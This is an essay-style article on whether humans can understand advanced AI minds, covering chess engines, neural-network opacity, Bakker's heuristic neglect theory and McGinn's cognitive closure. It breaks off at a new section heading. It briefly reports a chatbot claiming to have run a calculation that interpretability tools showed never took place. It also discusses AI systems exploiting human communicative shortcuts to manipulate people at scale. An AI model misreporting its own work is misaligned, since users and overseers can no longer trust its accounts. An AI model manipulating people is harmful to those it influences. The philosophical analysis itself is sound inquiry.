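# Can humans understand advanced AI minds? Cognitive limits and what they mean for philosophy

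## The question, and what "understanding a mind" can mean

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether humans can understand advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some think human cognition evolved to work from a few cues in familiar surroundings, so it may fail with minds that work very differently. The Canadian novelist and philosopher R. Scott Bakker is the best-known defender of this view. Critics answer that people already know a good deal about machines that outperform them, and that researchers keep learning more. Much of the dispute depends on what "understand" means and how strict a limit "cannot" implies.

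### A club player against an engine

Suppose a club player plays a strong chess engine, a program that searches for good moves. Chess players have an Elo rating, a number that rises when they win and falls when they lose. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, puts a good club player at 1600, a player of world-championship calibre at 2800 and the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544. The Elo formula gives the weaker side an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the difference in ratings. With a difference of 1,944 points, the formula predicts that the club player will score about one point in 72,000 games. We can safely predict that the engine will win, but the exact figure is unreliable because the rating difference is far larger than in the games people actually play, and engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

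Predicting the engine's next move is much harder, but sometimes possible. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) compared moves from tournament games with the first choice of Rybka 3, a leading engine of the time. Players rated 1600 had picked the engine's move 42.9 per cent of the time, and players rated 2700 had done so 56.3 per cent of the time. These players were choosing their own moves, not guessing Rybka's, but a club player who guesses the move they would play themselves should be right about as often as the 1600-rated players, since many positions have an obvious best move. At a rate of 42.9 per cent, if each guess were independent, ten in a row would be right about once in 4,700 attempts. Rybka searched only to a modest depth, at which it played no better than a top grandmaster, so the rate against a current engine may well be lower. When the engine moves a rook for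 no visible purpose, the club player may have no idea why.

Someone can foresee how a process will end without foreseeing its steps. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* compares the chess case to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict each turn but can confidently predict the destination, because the passenger knows where the driver wants to go and trusts the driver to get there.

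Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, makes the point more precise with an imaginary chess player. A forecaster writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, might make next. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, the forecaster expects the same from both. But if Deep Blue makes an unlikely move, it has probably found something good that the forecaster missed, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So the forecaster must also know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to wins, which the probabilities alone don't show. The article concludes that people are not helpless when facing a smarter mind, even if they cannot predict exactly what it will do.

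Engines also misjudge some positions that people judge correctly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule would end the game.

### Four kinds of understanding

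The club player understands the engine in some ways and fails to in others, and it helps to have separate names for them.

| Kind of understanding | What it consists in | What the club player has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive | Being able to say what the system will do | Good on the result, poor on the next move |
| Mechanistic | Being able to say how the system's parts produce what it does | Nothing, without studying the program |
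| Of reasons | Being able to follow what the system represents, wants or infers, and why that makes its act sensible | The overall aim, but often not the point of a move |
| Experiential | Knowing what it is like to be the system, if it is like anything | Nothing |

A person can have any one of these without the others. For example, someone who has never learned the rules of chess can predict from a rating list that Stockfish will beat the club player, without understanding Stockfish in any other sense.

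Someone can likewise understand a mechanism without being able to predict what it will do. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Its owner may know precisely how it works but not when it will turn the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come into the room. Another reader, responding to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, asks whether someone could work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper to find its exact move. In principle someone could, given an enormous amount of time. This person could predict every move and see every step that produced it without knowing that the game was chess. They would not understand the reasons for the moves, and it is debatable whether they would understand the mechanism, since they would follow the individual steps without seeing any overall pattern.

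People can also see the point of an act that they did not predict and could not explain mechanically. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made the now famous move 37 in the second game of a match. *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021) cites it as a solution that was unintelligible at the time and looked ingenious in retrospect. But a reason that people find afterwards may show why the move was good without showing what led the program to it. Asking the system does not always help. Fortune (2025) quotes Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, about a case in which a chatbot's output included a claim to have run a calculation. His team used tools to look inside the model and found no evidence that the calculation had taken place.

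Experiential understanding is most plainly separate from the other kinds in a person's own case. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that most people cannot explain how they recognise faces. They know what it is like to recognise an old schoolfriend, but they could not have said beforehand which classmates they would still know. By contrast, Deep Blue's programmers knew the machine's workings and its aim, but they could not tell from these whether there was anything it was like to be Deep Blue.

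### Three strengths of "cannot"

The claim that humans cannot understand some system also needs sorting, because it can mean any of the following:

- People cannot understand it by unaided intuition.
- No one person can understand it, even with tools such as instruments, software and written records.
- No human community can understand it with any tools at all, including explanations that other AI systems produce.

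A dispute in the philosophy of mathematics shows how much depends on which meaning of "understanding" we choose. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer, which checked more than a thousand configurations that no person could work through in a reasonable time. Beisbart (2021) recounts the dispute in *Opacity thought through*. Thomas Tymoczko held that mathematicians could not survey the proof, because they could not check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed every configuration, with the help of a computer. Tymoczko and Teller agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether a check that relies on a machine is still a check by people.

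The same ambiguity appears in the literature on opaque computer programs, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys. On his definition, as Beisbart reports it, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Only essential opacity is a permanent limit, and even that is defined relative to a single person. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, which depends on how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method produces its outcomes.

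Most of what people say about present systems fits the weaker readings. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers can follow, in real time, the steps that lead to a language model's output. This matters to anyone who has to act on the output at once, but it leaves open what a team of specialists might work out about the same output in six months. More worryingly, Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people looking at it. If he is right, making those people cleverer might not remove it.

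Arguments often establish only the weakest sense of "cannot" but are then cited as support for the strongest. Yampolskiy, for example, defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility, "by any human", of completely understanding a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. In support, he notes that entrance exams select students by ability, that no person has ever tested above an IQ of 250, and that people have limited memory and attention. These are limits on one person thinking alone, and scientists routinely get around such limits by dividing the work and using paper and computers to store more than anyone could remember. The evidence from exams therefore cannot support the words "by any human", though Yampolskiy also has formal arguments that do not depend on IQ and need a separate answer. His later *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the definition, including "by any human",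 and says that well-known impossibility results support it.

### Why the builders do not know

Deep Blue's programmers could state the criterion by which it chose moves, but the makers of most current AI systems cannot state an equivalent criterion for theirs, because of how they build them.

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The weights, together with some similar stored numbers, are the network's parameters, and they start out more or less random. During training, a procedure feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. People write the procedure and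 choose the examples, but they don't choose the final values of the parameters.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *How a LLM thinks* notes that most of a language model's training consists of this kind of prediction. Companies then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks, which produces the kind of system used in chatbots.

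*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand this code in an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights. Its makers can read every one of them and run any experiment they like, yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by gesturing at the weights. Developers still describe later, larger systems in similar terms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", and that the company does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

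Lillicrap and Kording think complete access gives so little understanding because nobody has found a short description. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go, although people have long tried to write them into instruction books. Recognising everyday things may be even harder to describe briefly, because it depends on many facts that don't follow from any general principle. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them, and a system that performs as well as people do has to store a great many such facts.

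Lillicrap and Kording doubt that we can understand brains the way we understand gases, where temperature and pressure give accurate predictions without anyone tracking the atoms. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep no trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They expect trained networks to resemble brains in this respect.

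They were writing in 2019, when research on the insides of networks was much less advanced, and they did not claim to have proved anything. They wrote that someone might yet find a way to understand a trained network, or prove that it is impossible, or that humans might never manage it but a more capable AI could. The strongest "cannot" depends on this last case, because such an AI might be able to explain the network to people. Yampolskiy expects this to fail. He thinks even an explanation from one AI to another will be either inaccurate or tied to the way a particular system encodes information.

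### The word "mind"

The phrase "AI mind" can mean just the organisation, whatever it turns out to be, that produces an AI system's behaviour. Stockfish has a mind in this sense, whether or not it is conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a similarly undemanding test for what he called intentional systems. As Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains it, a thing passes if people can predict what it will do by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires, even if it doesn't "really" have them. A good chess computer passes this test.

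Many people think this concedes too much. *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022) argues that theories treating the mind as an information processor, including neural network theories, have yet to explain how anyone subjectively grasps a meaning. On that view, a program can handle words without understanding any of them, and its "mind" is at best a figure of speech. Those who hold this view can still ask whether people can predict the machine and explain its mechanism, but they will say it has no reasons for people to follow and no experience for them to share.

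Fortune reports a different complaint from some AI experts, who say that people often can't understand each other's minds, or even their own, yet rely on one another every day. The comparison is partly fair, but people have similar bodies, childhoods and needs, and it is an open question how much their success in relying on one another depends on those similarities.

The evidence is of several kinds. Bakker reasons from the way human cognition evolved. The philosophers Colin McGinn and David Roden, along with Yampolskiy, argue more generally that some truths or some minds may lie beyond human reach, a condition McGinn calls cognitive closure. Psychologists have run experiments on how people judge artificial minds. Interpretability researchers have studied the internal workings of trained neural networks. Players of chess and Go, among others, have tried to learn from programs that beat them.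 Philosophers of mind and ethicists have begun to draw conclusions, some of which require only the weakest sense of "cannot" and some the strongest.

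## The evolutionary argument: minds built for scarce cues

Bakker is best known for his fantasy novels but also did doctoral work in philosophy. He has developed his theory of human cognition largely on his blog, Three Pound Brain. In *The Last Magic Show*, Bakker (2012) called an early version the Blind Brain Theory. He estimated there that the brain performs some 38,000 trillion operations per second and that only a tiny part of this reaches awareness. He proposed that several puzzling features of consciousness result from the missing information. The Blind Brain Theory later became part of a wider account, heuristic neglect theory, and in 2017 he presented his case in "On Alien Philosophy", published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

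Pieced together from these and other writings, and applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human cognition evolved to take in the information that paid off in our ancestors' surroundings, and it neglects most of the rest.
2. Other people's brains are far too complicated for us to predict by tracking what goes on in them, so we rely on a few cues, such as a face, a tone or a sentence.
3. The cues work because they track a biology that we share with the people we are reading.
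4. Artificial systems can supply the same cues without the biology.
5. So our reading of artificial systems misfires.
6. We do not notice, because we are blind to the limits of our own mental tools.

Step 5 follows only if nothing else about artificial systems, such as the human writing they learn from, keeps the cues reliable. The list omits this assumption.

### Predicting without knowing the causes

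Catching a high ball is a simple example of relying on cues. To calculate where the ball will land, a fielder would need its speed and angle, and ideally the spin and the wind. Bakker (2016), in *Dennett's Black Boxes (Or, Meaning Naturalized)*, describes how fielders instead fix their eyes on the ball and run so that it stays in the same place in their field of view. They back up if it seems to climb and run forward if it seems to sink. This brings them to the right spot without any knowledge of ballistics. Peter Hankins, who writes the blog Conscious Entities, adds that the method is not optimal, because it gets the hand there later than it could. He also notes that most people cannot say how they do it.

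The fielder's rule is a heuristic, a simple rule that solves a problem using few cues and works only while those cues indicate what they usually do. It relies on shallow information, meaning surface cues that let us predict something without knowing how it works. Deep information is about the causes and mechanisms that produce the behaviour we are predicting. Bakker calls thinking that relies on shallow information "source-insensitive" and thinking that traces causes "source-sensitive".

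He believes people understand one another much as fielders catch balls. When a colleague picks up her coat at five o'clock, we expect her to go home because we suppose she wants to and believes the working day is over. Philosophers call this belief-desire psychology. It usually works, even if we know nothing about how the other person's brain works.

*Enlightenment How?* (Bakker 2018) offers four facts in support. First, people seem to have separate capacities for reasoning about minds and about physical things. Infants show both within their first year, and adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, do badly on tests of intuitive physics but not on tests of intuitive psychology. Second, brains are extraordinarily hard to study. By Bakker's count, the US National Institutes of Health were to spend more than $113 billion on brain and behaviour research over six years. Third, people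 nevertheless predict each other instantly and without a sense of effort, so they must be using very little information. Fourth, the capacity for reasoning about minds is easy to trigger by mistake, as when viewers see a romantic drama in a film of moving geometric shapes.

Bakker's four facts make it likely that we read minds from easily detected cues and have special equipment for doing so. They are weaker evidence about how narrow that equipment is. An ability that appears in infancy may still grow a great deal with learning, and the facts don't show how far adults can extend it to new kinds of things.

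Bakker argues for the shared background by altering a fable of Daniel Dennett's. As Bakker retells it, researchers have two connected boxes. One box has two buttons, alpha and beta, and the other has a red, a green and a yellow light. Pressing alpha always turns on the red light, pressing beta always turns on the green one, and interfering with the signal between the boxes turns on the yellow one. The researchers open the boxes and can trace every physical step, but they cannot work out what all the cases of red have in common.

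Then the two hackers who built the boxes explain how they work. Each box contains a computer with a store of facts, one in English and the other in Swedish. Alpha sends a true statement, and the second computer lights red to signal agreement. Beta sends a false one, and the second computer lights green to signal disagreement. Yellow means that the second computer could not interpret the signal.

Dennett concludes that some real patterns show up only when we describe things in terms of truth, belief and meaning. Bakker focuses more on the hackers. If they had been aliens, he writes, their arrival would only have made the puzzle bigger. Their explanation helped because they and the researchers already had so much in common. If aliens had built the boxes, the researchers could have relied only on mechanical investigation.

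Bakker rejects the conclusion that alien machines are incomprehensible. He thinks it follows from Dennett's view that nothing can replace talk of beliefs and meanings, and he counts it against Dennett. Although Bakker argues that human intuition about minds is narrowly limited, here he defends the reach of mechanistic explanation.

### Blindness to the blindness

People use mental shortcuts, or heuristics, and Bakker's more distinctive claim is that we are also blind to what these heuristics leave out and to where they stop working. He calls this heuristic neglect. In *From Scripture to Fantasy*, an essay in *Cosmos and History*, Bakker (2017) illustrates it with findings about pain from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People who look back on a painful medical procedure rate it by roughly the average of its worst moment and its final moments, regardless of how long it lasted.

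Suppose that pain is rated from 0 to 10. One patient has a ten-minute procedure in which the pain peaks at 8 and ends at 7, so the remembered pain is about the average of the two, (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5. Another patient has the same ten minutes followed by ten more in which the pain fades to 1, so the average is (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5. The second patient suffered more but remembers a milder procedure, and the memory doesn't feel incomplete.

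Bakker infers that reflection on our own minds is probably "blind to its own blindness", and he uses this in a broad attack on traditional philosophy. But the pain research also shows how people can get past such blindness. Researchers asked patients to rate their pain at intervals during the procedure, then compared these ratings with the later ones. The comparison revealed a gap that the patients could not have found by searching their memories.

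Bakker also speaks of "medial neglect", blindness to the mechanics of one's own thinking while it is happening. In an interview with Krašovec and Bauer, in *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, he says that when he talks, he is aware of his subject but not of what his brain is doing, or even of his tongue moving in his mouth. Similarly, a person who shouts that there is a tiger in the bushes is thinking about the tiger, not about the thinking behind the shout.

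If he is right, this helps to explain step 6. Someone who finds a chatbot sympathetic is aware of that impression but not of the cue-reading that produced it. The process runs and feels the same whether the cues come from a friend or a program. The person may know that the chatbot is a program, but that knowledge has to come from a source other than the impression.

When our tools fail in this way, we are in what Bakker calls crash space. In the postscript to *Crash Space*, his 2015 short story about people who can adjust their own emotions, he defines it as a domain of problems that our mental tools appear suited to, although they "cannot seem to get the job done". He gives the example of watching someone have a psychotic episode. Our usual ways of reading people still seem to apply, but they no longer reliably track what is driving the behaviour.

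A crash space is worse than ordinary ignorance because nothing warns us that our intuition is failing, so we keep using it. Someone who has never learned Swedish, by contrast, knows that they cannot read a Swedish newspaper and will look for a translator. The intuition persists even after we are told about the problem. Bakker compares it to the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to face one way and then the other even though we know it is flat.

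Bakker uses the term for two different problems. In the first, cues no longer track what they used to, which is the problem with artificial systems. In the second, the cues are still reliable, but we have learned too much about the causes behind them. For example, discovering what happened in someone's brain when they acted can make us doubt that they acted freely. The argument about AI minds depends mainly on the first problem, but the second is important to his pessimism.

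### Cues without the biology

Bakker has returned to AI several times since chatbots became common. His post of 27 April 2026, *The 'Sapir Line' and the Ongoing AI Apocalypse* (Bakker, 2026), starts from the linguist Edward Sapir's description of non-verbal communication as a code "written nowhere, known by none, and understood by all". Bakker thinks the code can keep serving cooperation only if it stays unwritten. He expects AI systems to decipher it by learning from huge amounts of data, and companies to use the result for profit without the people they influence feeling coerced.

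Bakker gives the evolutionary reasoning more fully in "Artificial Meaning", which he posted in September 2025, noting that he thinks he wrote it in 2017 and that some of its sources are dated. He argues that our ability to read one another is largely a product of life as hunter-gatherers, when the only human-level intelligence around was human, so our ancestors gained nothing from being able to read any other kind. One of his examples is Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. A 2015 hack revealed that the site had used more than 70,000 bots to make partners seem plentiful. The bots were simple programs, but they apparently convinced millions of men.

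That example gives the argument about AI only limited support, because the argument requires people to misread systems they know to be artificial, and the site was hiding its bots. Deception of this kind also works between humans, as when people fall for forged letters. Bakker's other example, the 1960s chatbot Eliza, is closer to what the argument requires, because it drew strong emotional reactions from many users with little more than simple pattern-matching. Experiments are needed to test whether people still misjudge a system when they know what it is.

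Bakker's post of 22 April 2026, which came between the two pieces, is about Mythos, an Anthropic model that he says had found thousands of unknown security flaws ("zero-days") in a few weeks. He says software stays usable only as long as most of its flaws remain undiscovered, and he thinks the same is true of people. Human communication depends on a vast number of shortcuts that anyone who knew about them could exploit. These shortcuts were safe enough while only other humans could exploit them, since human conscious deliberation runs at what he puts at ten bits per second. He predicts that AI will soon exploit them far more skillfully than humans can.

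The comparison with software is loose, because an attack that works on one copy of a program will generally work on every identical copy, whereas people differ from each other and can become suspicious. They also have long experience with salesmen and propagandists. Bakker accepts that humans have always manipulated each other, but he replies that the scale matters. He asked Krašovec and Bauer to imagine a world, ten years on, with a hundred thousand chatbots for every human being. He presented this as a possibility and offered no calculation to support it.

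Bakker's argument in the list is that we will misread AI systems, but his 2026 posts are mostly about AI systems reading us. A system could manipulate people very well and still be easy to understand. We know how slot machines work and what they are for, for example, and people still lose money they cannot afford to lose. If Bakker is right about manipulation, the problem is serious, but it adds little to the case that AI minds are beyond our understanding.

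### When a few cues are enough

Bakker cites the psychologists Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer for the idea that people rely on "fast and frugal" tools. Todd and Gigerenzer are leading figures in ecological rationality, the study of what kinds of rules work well in what kinds of surroundings. Bakker draws on them to argue that such tools give up breadth of application more than accuracy, but they put much more emphasis on how well the tools work.

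Their best-known example comes from Gigerenzer and his colleague Daniel Goldstein, who asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. San Diego was larger, and about 62 per cent of the American students and all of the German students got this right. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, so they chose the city they recognised. This rule works because newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones. The Americans could not use it because they recognised both names. The rule would mislead anyone comparing a large but obscure city with a small town famous for a disaster.

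A rule that ignores information can even beat one that uses all of it. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein used 20 sets of real data to test several methods of judging which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two schools had the higher drop-out rate. One method, "take the best", goes through the cues in order of past reliability and decides on the first one that separates the two options. It used an average of 2.4 cues and was right in 71 per cent of new cases. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues, used an average of 7.7 and was right in 68 per cent. Regression had fitted the original data better, but partly by fitting noise.

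This research supports the claim that a heuristic works only while its cues track the right thing. It also suggests that Bakker ties heuristics too closely to ancestral surroundings. The German students did very well with a cue that depends on newspapers, which did not exist in those surroundings. The cue worked because it was correlated with the answer, however recently the correlation had arisen. To find out whether our cues will fail with an artificial system, we therefore have to check what they track in that system, because knowing that it is new is not enough.

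Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so some of the usual connections may survive. If a model has correctly answered several questions about tax law, it is probably more likely to get the next one right than a model that got them all wrong. Other connections break. When a person says they have just done a calculation, they usually have, but Anthropic's researchers found no trace of the calculation that their chatbot had reported. The connection between apology and discomfort is also likely to fail, since a person who apologises is usually uncomfortable about what they did, but a chatbot that apologises may not be. Bakker's premises give us good reason to expect failures like these, but we can't infer from them how common the failures will be.

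The same gap appears in an argument Bakker set out in 2018. The argument is that belief-desire psychology depends on certain things staying constant in our surroundings, that scientific progress keeps changing our surroundings, and that this progress will therefore cause belief-desire psychology to collapse. He immediately adds that this is an oversimplification. One problem is that progress changes many things, and only some of them affect the cues we use.

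Step 6, that we do not notice our mistakes, also seems too general. Fielders notice a mistake when they drop the ball. A club player who takes a chess engine's odd rook move for a blunder, and then loses, will be slower to do so next time. In cases like these, people can learn where a cue stops working, even if they never learn why. Bakker's claim is more plausible where people get no feedback. A programmer soon finds out whether a chatbot's code runs, but someone who believes that a chatbot is fond of them may never get any evidence either way.

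### Aristotle and the motionless Earth

Bakker's favourite illustration of neglect raises a problem for any strong conclusion from his argument. In the two blog posts on alien philosophy that Conscious Entities discusses, he imagines the Thespians, a species of social aliens whose senses evolved for finding food and mates and avoiding predators. Like us, they would be good at reading each other and baffled by their own minds. They would also believe that their planet stood still, as Aristotle believed the Earth did. He had a good argument. If the Earth moved, the stars should appear to shift against one another, as objects in a landscape do when seen from a train, but no one could see any such shift.

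Aristotle's reasoning was fine, but he had no idea how far away the stars are. The naked eye can resolve angles of about 60 arcseconds, or a sixtieth of a degree. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel found that the star 61 Cygni moved about 0.3 arcseconds to either side of its average position as the Earth went round the Sun. The total shift, 0.6 arcseconds, is about a hundredth of the smallest angle the eye can resolve.

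If a star moves p arcseconds to either side, its distance is about 206,265/p times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. For 61 Cygni, one of the nearest stars, p is 0.3, so it is nearly 690,000 times as far away as the Sun. For the full swing to reach 60 arcseconds, p would have to be 30, and the star would have to be only about 6,900 times as far away as the Sun. No star except the Sun is anywhere near that close. Aristotle could have watched the sky every night of his life without seeing the shift or any sign that he was missing something.

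Better instruments were only part of what changed this. The theory that the Earth goes round the Sun predicted the shift and how it should vary over the year, so astronomers knew what to look for. By Bessel's time, most of them had long accepted on other evidence that the Earth moves. Some of that evidence came from James Bradley, who looked for the same shift in the 1720s and found a different one, of about 20 arcseconds to either side, which comes from the Earth's speed. None of this improved anyone's intuition. Astronomers stopped relying on the feeling that the ground is motionless, though people still have it.

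The same goes for Bakker's premises about minds. They help to explain why our intuitions about an AI system may be wrong and still feel right, but they give us no reason to think that researchers with instruments and theories will fail to understand it. The premises support only the weakest of the three possible meanings of "humans cannot understand it", that we cannot do it by unaided intuition. Hankins makes much the same point about human minds at Conscious Entities: "Aristotle was wrong, but we got it right in the end". He asks why Bakker's theory should not itself be part of getting the mind right.

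Bakker largely agrees. In the comments below Hankins's article, another reader objects that if our minds are so ill-equipped to study themselves, we could never be sure that Bakker's theory was true. Bakker answers that we can't determine the nature of the stars by eye alone either, and that this has never stopped us from discussing them. Our capacity to think about our own thinking, he writes, "like the human eye, needs help". He had already allowed for this in his essay on Dennett, where he says that thinking that traces causes can be applied very widely, because there are always more causes to investigate, and that science has progressed by overcoming the limits of our senses.

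Bakker is pessimistic about what happens afterwards. When astronomers learned that the Earth moves, sailors could go on steering by the stars. Bakker thinks deep information about minds is different, because our everyday ways of understanding people work only as long as we ignore the causes of what they do. In the same comments he calls such information a potential "socio-cognitive pollution". He would probably say that a successful science of neural networks would not help us much in ordinary dealings with them. For example, an engineer who knows exactly how a chatbot produces its friendly tone will still hear it as friendly.

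He is probably right that the impression would persist, but people can learn to act against it. Pilots flying in cloud often feel level when they are turning. Training doesn't remove the feeling, but it teaches them to follow their instruments anyway, and this works well enough for airlines to fly in cloud every day. However, pilots need a lot of practice and instruments they can trust, and nobody has yet built a comparable instrument for conversations with a chatbot.

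Bakker could also object that stars were easy to study because they change so slowly. 61 Cygni barely changed in the more than two thousand years between Aristotle and Bessel. AI companies replace their models within months, and they have a commercial reason to make each one more appealing to talk to. In his 2018 essay, Bakker says the big question is how far and how fast humanity can change its surroundings. That worry is about whether research can keep pace with the companies, and it no longer depends on how human cognition evolved. Researchers do have an advantage over Bessel, because they can look inside a model and run it again under different conditions, and he could do neither with a star.

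## Arguments that some minds are beyond us in principle

If Bakker is right, intuition fails with artificial minds, but researchers may still come to understand them. Other philosophers and computer scientists have argued for a limit on human understanding that no instrument or theory would remove. Some reason from the fact that the human brain is a biological organ with particular abilities, and others try to prove the limit mathematically.

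### Closed to a rat, open to a monkey

*Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) gives the best-known version of the biological argument. McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and we may be able to grasp things that a monkey cannot, such as the concept of an electron. Electrons are no less real because monkeys cannot think about them. Since minds are products of biology, as bodies are, McGinn sees no reason to expect human concepts to cover everything that exists.

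McGinn adds an imaginary case that is closer to our own position. David Hume thought that all our ideas are copies of things we have perceived. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but that a creature could have a mind like that. It could never form the idea of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It might still notice that iron rusts and wonder why, but it would never understand the cause, even though there is nothing miraculous about rust.

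McGinn admits that this shows only that closure is possible. To argue that it actually occurs, he uses the case of consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but he argues that we can never grasp that property. Through introspection we can observe our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. A complete theory would also explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences, so anyone who grasped the theory would know what those experiences are like. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he thinks no human can know this.

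If the argument works, it limits our experiential understanding of an AI system that has experiences, but not the other kinds of understanding. McGinn thinks the theory is out of reach because it has to mention what an experience is like, and an explanation of why a chess engine moved its rook doesn't have to mention that.

The linguist Noam Chomsky had earlier divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls the existence of mysteries a truism. The genes that enable us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects that our cognitive abilities likewise come with limits. Rats cannot learn a maze whose correct turns depend on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. Mysteries are relative to a species,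 so ants and bees may grasp by instinct what baffles us.

It is hard to deny that such limits exist, but that doesn't tell us where they are. Chomsky has conceded that where he draws the line is partly a subjective judgement. Tools can also take us past some biological limits. We fly without wings of our own, and as Chomsky notes, people can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees with sophisticated instruments. *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021) discusses his suggestion that convergence is a mark of our ability to do science. This might give us a rough test, since investigators who keep converging on the same answers are probably not facing a mystery. It would be risky to infer from disagreement that they are facing one, because scientists disagreed about the existence of atoms for most of the nineteenth century and then settled the question.

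Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, objects to the example of the monkey. The monkey is not baffled by electrons, because it cannot understand the questions about them any more than the answers. We do understand the questions about consciousness, just as a club player can ask why the engine moved its rook. Dennett challenges McGinn to give an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely could not understand the answer. McGinn's creature with Hume's kind of mind would qualify, but it is imaginary. McGinn also mentions children, who are often in this position but grow out of it.

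Arithmetic offers a similar case. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, mentions the question of whether a certain digit of pi is 0. The digit's position is a number so large that the computer scientist Donald Knuth called it beyond human comprehension. Anyone who knows what pi is can understand the question, and the answer is either yes or no, but we may never find out which. This limit on knowledge isn't cognitive closure in McGinn's sense, because we lack the computing power to find the answer, not the concepts to understand it.

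Dennett also uses Chomsky's own linguistics to argue against him. Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor have praised our ability to understand an infinite number of sentences. Dennett asks why, if we can understand all of them, we couldn't understand the ones that best express the solution to a supposed mystery. This argument is too quick, because I can work out the grammar of a sentence about manifolds without knowing what a manifold is, and some grammatical sentences would take longer than a lifetime to read. His better argument is about tools. The brains we are born with probably can't manage long division without pencil and paper, let alone calculus, so we can infer little about people who have writing, mathematics and computers from the limits of the unaided brain.

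### Theories that are right but never feel right

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn confuses two senses of "understand". In the representational sense, people understand something if they have an accurate and coherent theory of it. In the psychological sense, they understand a theory if they can grasp it intuitively.

Whether a theory makes intuitive sense is separate from whether it is accurate. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy made intuitive sense to the people who learned it, but it was false. Physicists can describe the behaviour of subatomic particles accurately, although the idea that a particle can be in two places at once is deeply counterintuitive. McGinn writes of heads spinning and bizarre theories looming. Vlerick and Boudry reply that this shows, at most, that the true theory of consciousness would never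 feel right to us, and that scientists might find it anyway. They add that they have not ruled out that some things are closed to the human mind.

Their distinction is useful for AI, but we may care more about the psychological sense than they do. Chomsky's history of physics gives a reason. Galileo and his successors thought that understanding something meant explaining it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's law of gravity involved no pushing, and Newton himself thought it absurd that one body could act on another at a distance. Physicists accepted the law anyway because it worked. According to Chomsky, they gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

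Suppose researchers found equations that correctly predicted everything a medical AI system would recommend, but no one could make intuitive sense of them. A hospital could use the equations to predict when the system would fail. But a patient who asked why surgery was better than waiting might get no answer that she or her doctor could follow. People would have predictive and perhaps mechanistic understanding of the system without understanding its reasons.

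A list of a network's weights would give them even less. The list represents the network with perfect accuracy, but it isn't the connected account of the relevant facts that Vlerick and Boudry require.

### Running a program and understanding it

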